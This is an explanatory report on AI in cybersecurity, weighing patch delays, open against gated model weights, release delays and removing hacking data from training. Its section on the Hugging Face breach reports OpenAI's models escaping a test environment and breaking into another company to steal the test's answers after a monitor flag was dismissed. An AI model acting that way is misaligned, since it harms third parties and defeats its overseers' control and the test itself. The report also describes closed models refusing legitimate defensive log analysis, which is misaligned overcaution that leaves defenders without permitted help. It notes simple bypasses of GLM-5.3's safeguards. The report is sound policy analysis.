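Hospital infusion pumps are harder to patch than a browser, which can download an update in the background and install it at the next restart. The pump's manufacturer has to check that the new software still delivers the right dose, and then a technician may have to collect the pumps from the wards and update them one at a time. Since 2023 American law has required manufacturers of new internet-connected medical devices to plan for security updates, but hospitals still use many older devices that the law does not cover.

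The blogger jyn argued in September 2026 that deploying patches had become the hard part of security, because critical systems often need physical access or a carefully staged rollout. jyn wrote that a new Linux patch does not help a power grid that runs Windows Server 2012. Microsoft ended regular support for that version of Windows in 2023 and paid security updates in October 2026. Industrial controllers are also hard to patch, because they run pumps and turbines that operators may stop for maintenance only once or twice a year, and some contracts guarantee that a system will stay in service.

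In such places an N-day can stay usable for a decade. EconoTimes reports that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the core of Linux and wrote working exploits for 948 of them. Linux runs inside many routers, medical devices and controllers whose owners rarely update them. An attacker with a similar model could take the list of fixes that a device never received and have the model write exploits for those known flaws until one worked.

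The effect of faster exploit writing depends on how quickly owners patch their machines. For example, a company might patch 90% of its office computers within seven days but take 180 days to patch 90% of its industrial controllers. If each group patches the same fraction of its remaining unpatched machines each day, the share still exposed after *t* days is 0.1^(*t*/7) for the computers and 0.1^(*t*/180) for the controllers.

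| Time the attacker needs to build an exploit | Office computers still unpatched | Industrial controllers still unpatched |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 100 | 8,360 |
| 7 days | 1,000 | 9,140 |
| 3.5 days | 3,160 | 9,560 |
| 12 hours | 8,480 | 9,940 |

Cutting the attacker's time from 14 days to seven exposes ten times as many office computers but only 9% more controllers. The company can bring the number of exposed computers back to 100 by patching twice as fast. The controllers' owners would have to patch almost 26 times as fast as they do now to get the number of exposed controllers down to 1,000 by day seven.

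AI could still make a significant difference to controllers. They were already exposed for months after every fix, but they were often protected because few people had the skill or patience to write an exploit for an obscure pump controller. Suppose a controller has 100 known flaws that its owner has not patched, and attackers have working exploits for five of them. If a downloadable model lets them build exploits for 40, they have eight times as many ways in, however many days each exploit takes. No published test has shown that open models can do this for industrial equipment, but it is the most plausible way they would add to the danger.

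Patching is also only part of the defense. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches found that attackers exploited a vulnerability in 31% of cases, according to Hive Security. This was the most common way in, but most breaches began by other means, such as stolen passwords. In the July 2026 attacks on American water systems, operators could have protected the exposed controllers without a patch by disconnecting them from the internet or putting them behind a separate network that requires a second proof of identity.

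These measures take staff and money, which small utilities and public hospitals often lack. jyn wants governments to set deadlines for fixing serious flaws and to pay for the work, and fears that otherwise cheap AI searches will produce many warnings that nobody acts on. A town with one part-time technician gains little from a model that finds 50 flaws in its waterworks overnight if the technician can fix only two a month.

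## Do defenders need the weights themselves?

Some defenders need weights they can run themselves, mainly to keep sensitive data in-house, work on networks cut off from the internet, or avoid losing access in an emergency. Many more need only a capable model that doesn't refuse security work, which a developer can provide through gated access. After OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 helped the company investigate when closed models blocked its requests. But GLM-5.2 was far worse at writing exploits than Mythos Preview, so the case does not show that defenders need the weights of the strongest hacking models.

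### Ability, refusals and control

Suppose a company that makes valve software for 300 water utilities wants to check its code before an attacker does. It needs a model that is good enough to find a mistake in the login page and won't refuse because the request looks like hacking. It may also need its own copy of the model, for instance because its contracts forbid sending the code to anyone else. Gated access can meet the first two needs, but only published weights give the company its own copy. People who defend open weights often treat all three needs as one.

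Hardly anyone disputes that defenders need capable models. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that defenders must master AI attack tools before criminals do. But they would keep those tools unpublished, confine them to audited test networks, and use what they learn there to train agents that can only defend. The disagreement is therefore over whether defenders need the weights to avoid refusals and control the model themselves.

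### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs the main website for downloading open models. In July an AI agent got into its systems through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agent reached a limited set of internal data and the company found no sign of tampering with public models.

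Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack and wanted to use AI to reconstruct what had happened. It first tried hosted frontier models, starting with one from a leading American company, according to Fortune (2026). The providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days. None of the attacker's data or the credentials in the log left the company's systems.

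Days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack. Its staff had been testing how well the models could write exploits, with refusals reduced and the usual filters off. The models found a way out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity by the models on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop.

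Andrew Ng, the AI researcher who co-founded Coursera, took the episode as proof that open models make defense easier. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Ng (2026) writes that a closed model attacked, other closed models refused to help the defenders, and an open model helped them. He is right about the refusals, but the attack is weaker evidence because OpenAI had removed protections that its public models have. The attack shows that keeping weights private doesn't prevent accidents at the developer, which is a different problem from criminals downloading the model.

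Gated access might have solved most of Hugging Face's problem. OpenAI had run a program for vetted defenders since February, but it admitted Hugging Face only after the attack. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, it could probably have had the log analyzed without being blocked, but it would have had to send the log to OpenAI, whose models had broken in. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own machines before an incident. It adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

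The job also required less hacking skill than Mythos Preview has. GLM-5.2 was good enough to make sense of the attack, even though it did much worse than Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Withholding the weights of a model like Mythos Preview would not have stopped Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2.

### Why closed models refuse security work

Ng (2026) writes in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* that his own team had a similar experience soon afterwards, when it asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to look for security flaws in OpenWorker, an open-source agent he had helped create. One stopped early, and the team would have had to switch from the other to a less capable model. The team finished the review with two open models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Ng says this gave it confidence in the software's security, but he does not list any flaws that the open models found. He was also promoting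 OpenWorker, which the team used to run the open models.

Fable 5's refusals are partly deliberate. Anthropic divides security requests into four groups:

- **Prohibited uses**, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power plant, which the filters should always block.
- **High-risk uses**, such as writing exploits, testing break-ins, or finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find. The filters should block these too, until Anthropic has better ways to identify trustworthy users.
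- **Low-risk uses**, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these but still blocks a large fraction as a safety margin.
- **Benign uses**, such as fixing known flaws, analyzing logs and responding to incidents, which the filters should allow.

Ng's request probably fell into the high-risk or low-risk group, so Anthropic would have expected some refusals. Blocking Hugging Face's log analysis would clearly have been an error under these rules, but Hugging Face has not said which company's filters blocked it.

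The high-risk group matters most for critical infrastructure because it includes security assessments of industrial control systems, payment networks and the core of the telephone network. A waterworks that asked Fable 5 to test its own pump controllers should therefore expect a refusal, even though SB 1047 was meant to prevent harms such as an attack on those controllers.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models complete advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary customers. Vetted defenders on Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of OpenAI's program, use the same model without its outer filters, but it still completed only 2% because it was also trained to refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialized model for the higher tier, Daybreak Red, completed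 95%. The test leaves out everyday defensive work such as reading logs, so it does not show that Blue is useless to most defenders.

Both companies have loosened their restrictions. OpenAI's previous specialized model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3% of the same requests, and OpenAI says the new one is a response to researchers' complaints about persistent refusals. *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026) reports that many defenders were having the same trouble with other frontier models. In November Anthropic released Fable 5.2. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as before, which would mean that many of the earlier refusals protected nobody.

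### Who gets through the gate

Anthropic began by choosing organizations whose software many others rely on. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that in June it added about 150 organizations to the original 50 or so. The new ones came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and health care providers. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people each, and few local utilities could meet that standard. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organizations had spent two months lobbying for access.

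In August Anthropic gave defenders another way to use Mythos 5. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that business customers can have the model scan their own code and suggest patches. They see the results but can't give the model instructions, so they can't ask it for an exploit. In October the company expanded its Cyber Verification Program for security professionals to three tiers, each of which includes Mythos 5.1, according to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Its public models still "block most cyber work".

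OpenAI's program relies more on checking identities. OpenAI launched it in February (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026), and Willison (2026) notes that users could verify themselves with a photograph of a government ID. For the most permissive model they had to submit a further application, which he thought did not feel very different from Project Glasswing. OpenAI also controls access through monitoring and legal attestations, and since September it has required individual members to use hardware security keys.

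By September about 2,000 organizations and workspaces had approval, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). OpenAI also promised $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support. Water and power utilities, small banks and open-source maintainers get priority, starting in the United States. A week later, in *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI promised Daybreak Blue at half price to every verified federal, state, local or tribal government body in the country.

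| Defender | What Anthropic offers | What OpenAI offers |
|---|---|---|
| Small software firm | Mythos scans of its own code on an Enterprise plan; it can apply for verification | It can apply for Daybreak Blue or Red |
| Volunteer maintainer | Possible help from organizations that share a $35 million fund of usage credits | Free scanning for some projects; the maintainer can apply for a subsidy |
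| American town's waterworks | It can apply for verification, or use security products built on Mythos | Daybreak Blue at half price if it counts as a government body |
| Foreign power company | Project Glasswing, if Anthropic selects it | It can apply, but the subsidies started in the United States |

OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that applying does not guarantee funding or access to a model. Free credits also do little for a project with nobody to use them, as The Next Web (2026) points out about Anthropic's fund.

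Foreign defenders depend on American decisions as well as on the companies. The Next Web writes that Europe's access to Mythos "took a standoff to arrange". *'Ukraine is already on the front line'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI opened Daybreak to Ukraine in September to protect civilian infrastructure. Ukraine's national response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025, the year before the program existed.

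### Does the gate concentrate protection?

Anthropic itself wrote in June that "hundreds of thousands" of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. If the number is 200,000, Anthropic's roughly 200 partners at the time were 0.1% of it, and OpenAI's 2,000 approvals in September would be 1%. Hugging Face argued in April that open models narrow the gap between attackers and defenders by spreading abilities that a few rich organizations would otherwise keep to themselves.

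The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) makes the political side of this argument. The Washington think tank worries that restrictions let a few companies and government agencies control who can defend themselves, and draw money and attention away from patching. Its best example is the suspension of June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos. Anthropic withdrew both models because it could not easily separate foreign users from American ones, so vetted users of Mythos 5 lost access too. The paper concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but opposes lasting restrictions.

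A model can protect many people even if few have access to it. When Mozilla fixes a flaw that Mythos Preview found, every Firefox user who installs the update benefits. Giving access first to the makers of the most widely used software is therefore a sensible way to protect many people quickly.

Restricted access does much less for unusual software. The firm that makes the water utilities' valve program has 300 customers and would probably not have been on Anthropic's list in April. Zhuo and colleagues argue that AI will make such targets more attractive, because attackers used to ignore niche systems that took too much human labor to study. Restricted access may therefore leave out the defenders who face the largest increase in attacks. Their situation is the strongest argument for wider access, although products that return only patches could help many of them without anyone publishing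 weights.

Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety nonprofit SaferAI, thinks the defensive case for open models is overstated. The Next Web quotes him as saying that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", and reports his view that attackers move faster than defenders because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, had said that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. That is true of a patch that everyone installs, but many hospitals take months to install patches.

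Defenders also have to deal with many more flaws than attackers do. Suppose a hospital's systems have 100 exploitable flaws, and an attacker with a good model has a 30% chance of finding each one. If the hospital fixes 95, the attacker still has an 83% chance of finding at least one of the remaining five (1 − 0.7⁵). Even with 99 fixed, the chance is 30%. An attacker who finds nothing can move on to another hospital. Zhuo and colleagues note that an attacker who can cheaply try thousands of targets makes a profit even if most attempts fail.

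A defender who notices a later step of the attack can still interrupt it. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring caught the July intrusion, but only after the agent had stolen credentials. A small hospital with nobody watching its network at the weekend can't interrupt an attack this way, so the imbalance between attackers and defenders is worst there.

If the hospital could use the model through a gated service, it could fix the same 95 flaws while the attacker had to work without the model. Papadatos therefore has a strong argument against publishing a model that attackers cannot match, provided hospitals actually get access. The argument is much weaker once an equally good open model exists.

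### What a private copy adds

Privacy is the best reason for defenders to want the weights. A log from a break-in can contain working passwords, patients' names and a map of the victim's network. Some organizations allow hosted models only if the provider agrees to keep none of their data. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warns that the company may limit such arrangements for its most permissive models because it wants to see how people use them. A hospital could therefore pass every check for access and still be unable to use the model under its own privacy rules.

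A private copy also works without an internet connection. Some power stations keep their control networks off the internet, and a hosted model can't inspect a machine on such a network unless someone carries the data out. With the weights on a computer inside the plant, engineers could inspect those machines without opening a path that an intruder might use. They would have to protect that computer, because an intruder who reached it could use the model too.

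It is less clear that running the weights themselves saves defenders money. At hosted prices, GLM-5.2 cost about $9 less per task than Opus 4.6 in AISI's comparison, which would save a firm running 500 tasks a month about $4,500 a month. Eight chips are enough for a firm to run GLM-5.2 itself. Renting them at $3 an hour each costs about $1,700 for a three-day investigation, or $210,000 to keep them ready all year. Renting them only in an emergency is much cheaper, but the firm's data then goes to the company that owns the chips. For a small utility, subsidized hosted access may be cheaper and easier to manage.

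Anyone with the weights can also train the model on their own data. Hugging Face presents this as a benefit for high-stakes organizations that handle sensitive data. A utility could, for example, train a copy on years of records from its pump controllers. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* says customers can't train the company's specialized model this way, although it can search files they supply. Searching files may be enough when the model needs information from an obscure manual, but it is less likely to be enough when the model has to recognize normal activity at one plant. Neither company has published a test showing how much local training improves defense.

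### Have open models fixed flaws that closed ones would have missed?

Most of the repairs on the public record involved closed models. OpenAI said in April that Codex Security, its tool for finding and fixing flaws, had contributed to fixes for more than 3,000 serious vulnerabilities. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's Claude Security helped patch more than 2,100 in three weeks while running on Opus 4.8, a publicly available model. Many defenders therefore needed neither the weights nor access to a restricted model.

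The evidence for open models is weaker. Z.ai's figure of 2,436 is the number of vulnerabilities discovered, and Z.ai could have found them with its own model without publishing the weights. Hugging Face closed the holes that the intruder had used. It credits GLM-5.2 with analyzing the attack but does not say that the model found those holes. Ng's team might have got an adequate review from a closed model, since Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8.

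These totals probably make open models look less useful than they are. OpenAI and Anthropic can count repairs made through their own products and have a commercial reason to publish the figures. A hospital that fixes its scheduling software with a downloaded model has no reason to tell Z.ai, and it may prefer that nobody learns the software was vulnerable. A fair comparison would give similar organizations the same budget and staff, let some use a gated model and others an open one, and count the flaws still on their machines six months later.

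## Would a short delay or removing hacking data from training be enough?

Neither measure, in the form developers have tried so far, would be enough for a model that hacks much better than anything the public can download. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks, which gave most defenders too little time to fix much. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the released model still solved 81% of the company's exploitation tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material. A delay of about five months would do more, because other developers have recently needed about that long to publish a comparable model.

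### Z.ai's two-week delay

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after finishing its security assessments and strengthening its safeguards (Baptista and Chen, Reuters, 14 August 2026). It delayed them because of the model's hacking ability, which had developed "faster than we expected", according to Z.ai's download page for the model, *GLM-5.3*. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, training the model to find flaws also improved its skill at exploiting them more than the company had intended. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Reuters he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously given safety publicly as a reason for delaying weights.

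During the delay, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Neither Reuters nor Axios named them, so it is hard to judge how much important software they looked after. Z.ai was selling GLM-5.3 as a hosted service before the weights came out, with subscriptions from $18 a month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The delay therefore kept attackers from having private copies, but the public could still use the model.

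Z.ai trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights, so the screening and monitoring don't apply to a copy someone runs privately. Neither does Z.ai's "trusted access" program, which was meant to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Fasano and colleagues later found that simple techniques usually got past the released model's safeguards.

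Z.ai released the weights on schedule or slightly early. *GLM-5.3*, an article by the Italian technology firm noze, dates the files to 25 August, while a Chinese news report, also titled *GLM-5.3*, puts Z.ai's official announcement on the evening of 28 August. The license lets almost anyone use, modify and sell the model, but a company with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a Z.ai security review before offering it to others as a hosted service. The review requirement therefore applies to the largest cloud companies, which are the most able to monitor their customers, but not to the small hosting firms that a criminal might prefer.

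Two weeks is also close to an ordinary launch schedule. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model, as Commey notes, and planned to publish K3.1 Pro's within 12 days of its announcement. In 2019, OpenAI waited 264 days to publish the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it was worried about misuse.

A short delay can still be useful for testing. The British and American institutes published their joint results for Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot's deadline for the weights, so outsiders can do a first assessment in under two weeks if the developer gives them access. CAISI and Anthropic published their assessments of GLM-5.3 on 17 and 29 September, respectively, when anyone could already download the model. But testing before release protects the public only if the developer is willing to extend the delay or cancel the release when the results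 are bad.

### The argument over GLM-5.3

On 17 August, while the weights were still private, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he expected open-weight models with hacking skills at or near the state of the art to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to GLM-5.3's launch page. OpenAI sells access to closed models, so it benefits if customers think open rivals are dangerous, and its own models had broken into Hugging Face a month earlier. Neither fact makes the warning wrong, but it is hard to check because Brockman didn't say how large the acceleration would be or when it would happen.

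Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers need advanced tools too, and that a few closed-model companies should not control them. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," it wrote. It also started Open Source Shield, a program that audits selected open-source projects and gives them access to a model for defensive work.

Z.ai could run that program on its own servers without publishing the weights. Publishing them mainly helps defenders who want to work without Z.ai, such as a maintainer unwilling to send details of an unfixed flaw to a company that Chinese law can compel to assist intelligence work.

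### How long a head start has to be

A head start protects a system only if its defenders finish their work before attackers get an equally capable model. Attackers may find a substitute during the delay, and if they don't, they get the model itself when the delay ends. Commey gives the chance that the defenders finish first as:

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders with early access put protection in place, λ is the rate at which sophisticated attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the delay in years. The fraction μ/(μ + λ) is the chance that defenders would finish first if there were no time limit. The rest of the formula is the chance that either side finishes before the delay ends.

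Commey's illustrative rates are 2.5 per year for defenders, who would take almost five months on average to deploy protection, and 0.95 per year for attackers. With no time limit, defenders would finish first 72% of the time. But there is only a 12% chance that either side finishes within two weeks, so with a two-week delay the chance that defenders deploy protection first is about 9%. With a five-month delay it is about 55%.

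Attackers are not the main problem in the two-week case. If they had no chance at all of finding a substitute, the figure would still be only about 9%, because most defenders need longer than two weeks. The table keeps Commey's rate for attackers and varies how long defenders take:

| Average time defenders need | Protected first, two-week delay | Protected first, five-month delay |
|---|---|---|
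| One week | 85% | 98% |
| One month | 36% | 92% |
| Almost five months (Commey's rate) | 9% | 55% |
| Two years | 2% | 16% |

A browser maker with automatic updates might be near the top of the table, and a waterworks that stops its pumps for maintenance once a year would be near the bottom. A two-week delay can therefore help some software while doing almost nothing for the equipment SB 1047 was most concerned with.

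The rates are assumptions, and simplifications in the formula could make these figures misleading. The formula assumes defenders are as likely to finish on the first day as on any later day. In practice, somebody has to find a flaw, write a patch and test it before anyone can install it. If those steps took at least ten days, a two-week delay would leave only four days for defenders to finish, and the chance of success would fall from 9% to about 3%.

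The formula also describes a single typical deployment. If 300 water utilities each had a 9% chance of being protected, the average number protected would be about 27, or about 166 if the chance were 55%. But all 300 depend on the same supplier for the patch, so if the supplier is late, none will be ready.

Commey's formula is too optimistic because it leaves out patches that don't work and leaks by the organizations that get early access. PHP2Shell showed how easily a secret can leak, since attackers were trying to use the flaws four days before the fix. Giving more partners early access would protect more software but also make a leak more likely.

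Other simplifications make the formula too pessimistic. It counts a defender who finishes the day after publication as a failure, even though attackers need time to set up the model and build an exploit. It also leaves out defenders outside the selected group who find another capable model during the delay.

A longer delay is not always much better. In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average and attackers find a substitute in three months. A one-year delay then succeeds 11% of the time, and an unlimited delay would hardly do better. Commey therefore recommends tying the release to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems, instead of to the calendar alone.

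### What Kimi K3.1 Pro lost

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), the company had removed hacking-related material from the training text and from the practice environments where the model learns by trial and error, but kept general coding. Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

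It may also have had a legal reason. A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. The rules were only a draft, but a company that publishes weights worldwide might well want to avoid falling under them.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test, which asks models to exploit real software flaws:

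| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

K3.1 Pro improved on K3 by 47.7 percentage points with the cuts and would have improved by 57.2 without them, so it kept about five sixths of the gain. Moonshot achieved its narrower aim on this test, because the released model scored below an open model that attackers could already use, while the uncut version would have scored above it. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account of the cuts frank but points out that nobody outside the company could check the numbers before the weights were released.

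Removing hacking data from training would hinder some attacks more than others. If any one of three flaws would let an attacker in and the model had an independent 81% chance of exploiting each, he would succeed 99.3% of the time, compared with 99.9% using a model trained on the full data. If he needed all three, for example to break into a browser, escape its sandbox and then take over the computer, his chance would fall from 74% to 53%. Removing the data would therefore do little for a neglected network with many weaknesses but would give a well-defended one more protection.

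They also did not stop K3.1 Pro from matching Mythos 5 on AISI's three new simulated networks. Carrying out a whole attack depends heavily on planning, using tools and recovering from mistakes, which a model can learn from ordinary work. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes training across hundreds of fields with much more computation than K3's post-training used.

### Why general coding skill fills the gap

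Fixing a crash and exploiting it both require working out which input caused it and what happened in the computer's memory. Removing exploit code and hacking exercises from the training data leaves the model with most of this knowledge, and removing all of the knowledge would make it bad at programming.

Moonshot also started cutting data late. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, so the cuts probably could not remove what K3 had already learned.

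Studies that filter data from the start of training show much larger effects, but they concern other subjects. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch without text about biological threats. The models resisted relearning the subject even after training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, and their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) similarly removed medical material. Their largest filtered model did about as well on medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation.

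These results show that filtering can work for a body of knowledge with fairly clear boundaries. Hacking lacks such boundaries, because the code that triggers a flaw may also be the test that proves a patch works. A model can also work out some techniques missing from its training by running an exploit, seeing how it fails and trying again. The *Deep Ignorance* models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, and an attacker can give a filtered model a patch, a manual or an old exploit to start from.

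Kimi K3 writes exploits poorly, which may be evidence that a lack of hacking data in training weakens this skill. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects this weakness to an accusation by Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, that Moonshot had trained K3 on the best answers of Anthropic's Fable. Fable blocks most requests for exploits, so its answers would have contained little hacking to copy. Even if this explanation is right, K3.1 Pro overcame most of the weakness within three months, although Moonshot had removed hacking material from its training.

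### Could an attacker put the skill back?

Moonshot's uncut version shows that the same base model can reach 90.5% with the right training. An attacker would need suitable exercises, people who know how to train large models, and a lot of hardware. Computation alone might not be a serious obstacle. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with 104 billion active parameters on 10 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^21 operations, which would cost around $11,000 at the chip prices used earlier for GLM-5. Learning by trial and error costs more, since the model has to generate each attempt and a computer has to run it, but a successful ransomware gang could afford even ten times that sum.

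The published evidence on retraining is mixed. Further training alone made GLM-5.3 much better than GLM-5.2 at writing exploits, but Z.ai is a large company with expert staff. OpenAI tried to train gpt-oss to hack, with little success. K3.1 Pro is far more capable than gpt-oss, so retraining might work better on it. No one has published a test of whether retraining can restore what Moonshot removed.

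For now, few attackers have a reason to retrain K3.1 Pro. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored higher on Moonshot's own test, and downloading it is much easier than retraining a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

### What the cuts cost defenders

Moonshot says open-weight models help more organizations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. The cuts make K3.1 Pro less useful for one part of this work, writing working exploits to prove that flaws are real. Such proof can persuade a busy maintainer to fix a flaw first. If a company had 100 exploitable flaws and the test scores carried over, the model without the cuts would prove about 90 of them and the released model about 81. The number left unproven would roughly double, from about 10 to 19.

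Removing hacking data from training may hurt defenders more than attackers, because a defender wants to close every hole and an attacker needs only one. Moonshot could reduce this harm by hosting a version trained with the hacking data for vetted defenders, but that would not help those who need a private copy.

The loss is smaller for everyday work. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5, so it can probably still write most patches well. Removing hacking material could also affect how well a model notices security mistakes in code it reviews, which that test does not measure.

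### Delay, data removal, safeguards and withholding compared

Trained refusals are the cheapest of the partial measures. Commey assumes, for illustration, that they deter 62% of misuse by opportunists and make the model 13% less useful for defense. If opportunists would otherwise do $100 million of damage a year and defenders would prevent $200 million, refusals would avoid $62 million of damage and cost $26 million in lost protection. They would not be worthwhile if they deterred less than 26% of the misuse. GLM-5.3's weak refusals might fall below that level.

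| Measure | Whom it slows | For how long | Cost to defenders | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week delay | Attackers who want a private copy | Two weeks | Very small | The developer can extend or cancel it until the weights are out |
| Five-month delay | Attackers with no comparable model | Five months, or less if a rival publishes first | Those without early access wait too | Same as for a two-week delay |
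| Removing hacking data | Attackers who rely on this model, especially for difficult targets | Until they retrain it or find a better open model | Weaker exploit testing | Possibly, by a skilled team with enough hardware |
| Removable safeguards | Mostly unskilled users | Until they find a workaround or a modified copy | Some refusals of legitimate work | Yes, by anyone able to retrain the model |
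| Indefinite withholding | Attackers who cannot steal the model or find an equal | Recently about four to seven months | No private copies; some get no access at all | The developer can publish at any time; a theft would also end it |

The figure for how long indefinite withholding delays attackers comes from AISI's estimate of how far open models trail closed ones. If a rival publishes an equally capable model after five months, withholding the weights forever delays attackers no longer than withholding them for five months, but defenders never get a private copy of that particular model. If rivals slow down, a fixed five-month delay might end too soon.

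A developer could deal with this uncertainty by setting conditions in advance for publishing the weights. It could withhold them until an equally capable open model exists, or until the makers of specified critical software have fixed the flaws its model found and most users have installed the updates. Meeting the second condition might take years for industrial equipment, so the developer would have to decide which systems to wait for.

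Removing hacking data from training can be enough when a model is only slightly better at hacking than existing open models. Moonshot's model needed to drop about five percentage points on the company's own test to fall below DeepSeek's model, and it dropped 9.5. Data removal would not have made Mythos Preview safe to publish in April. If that model had lost a tenth of its ExploitBench score, it would still have scored about 51%, more than twice GLM-5.2's score two months later.
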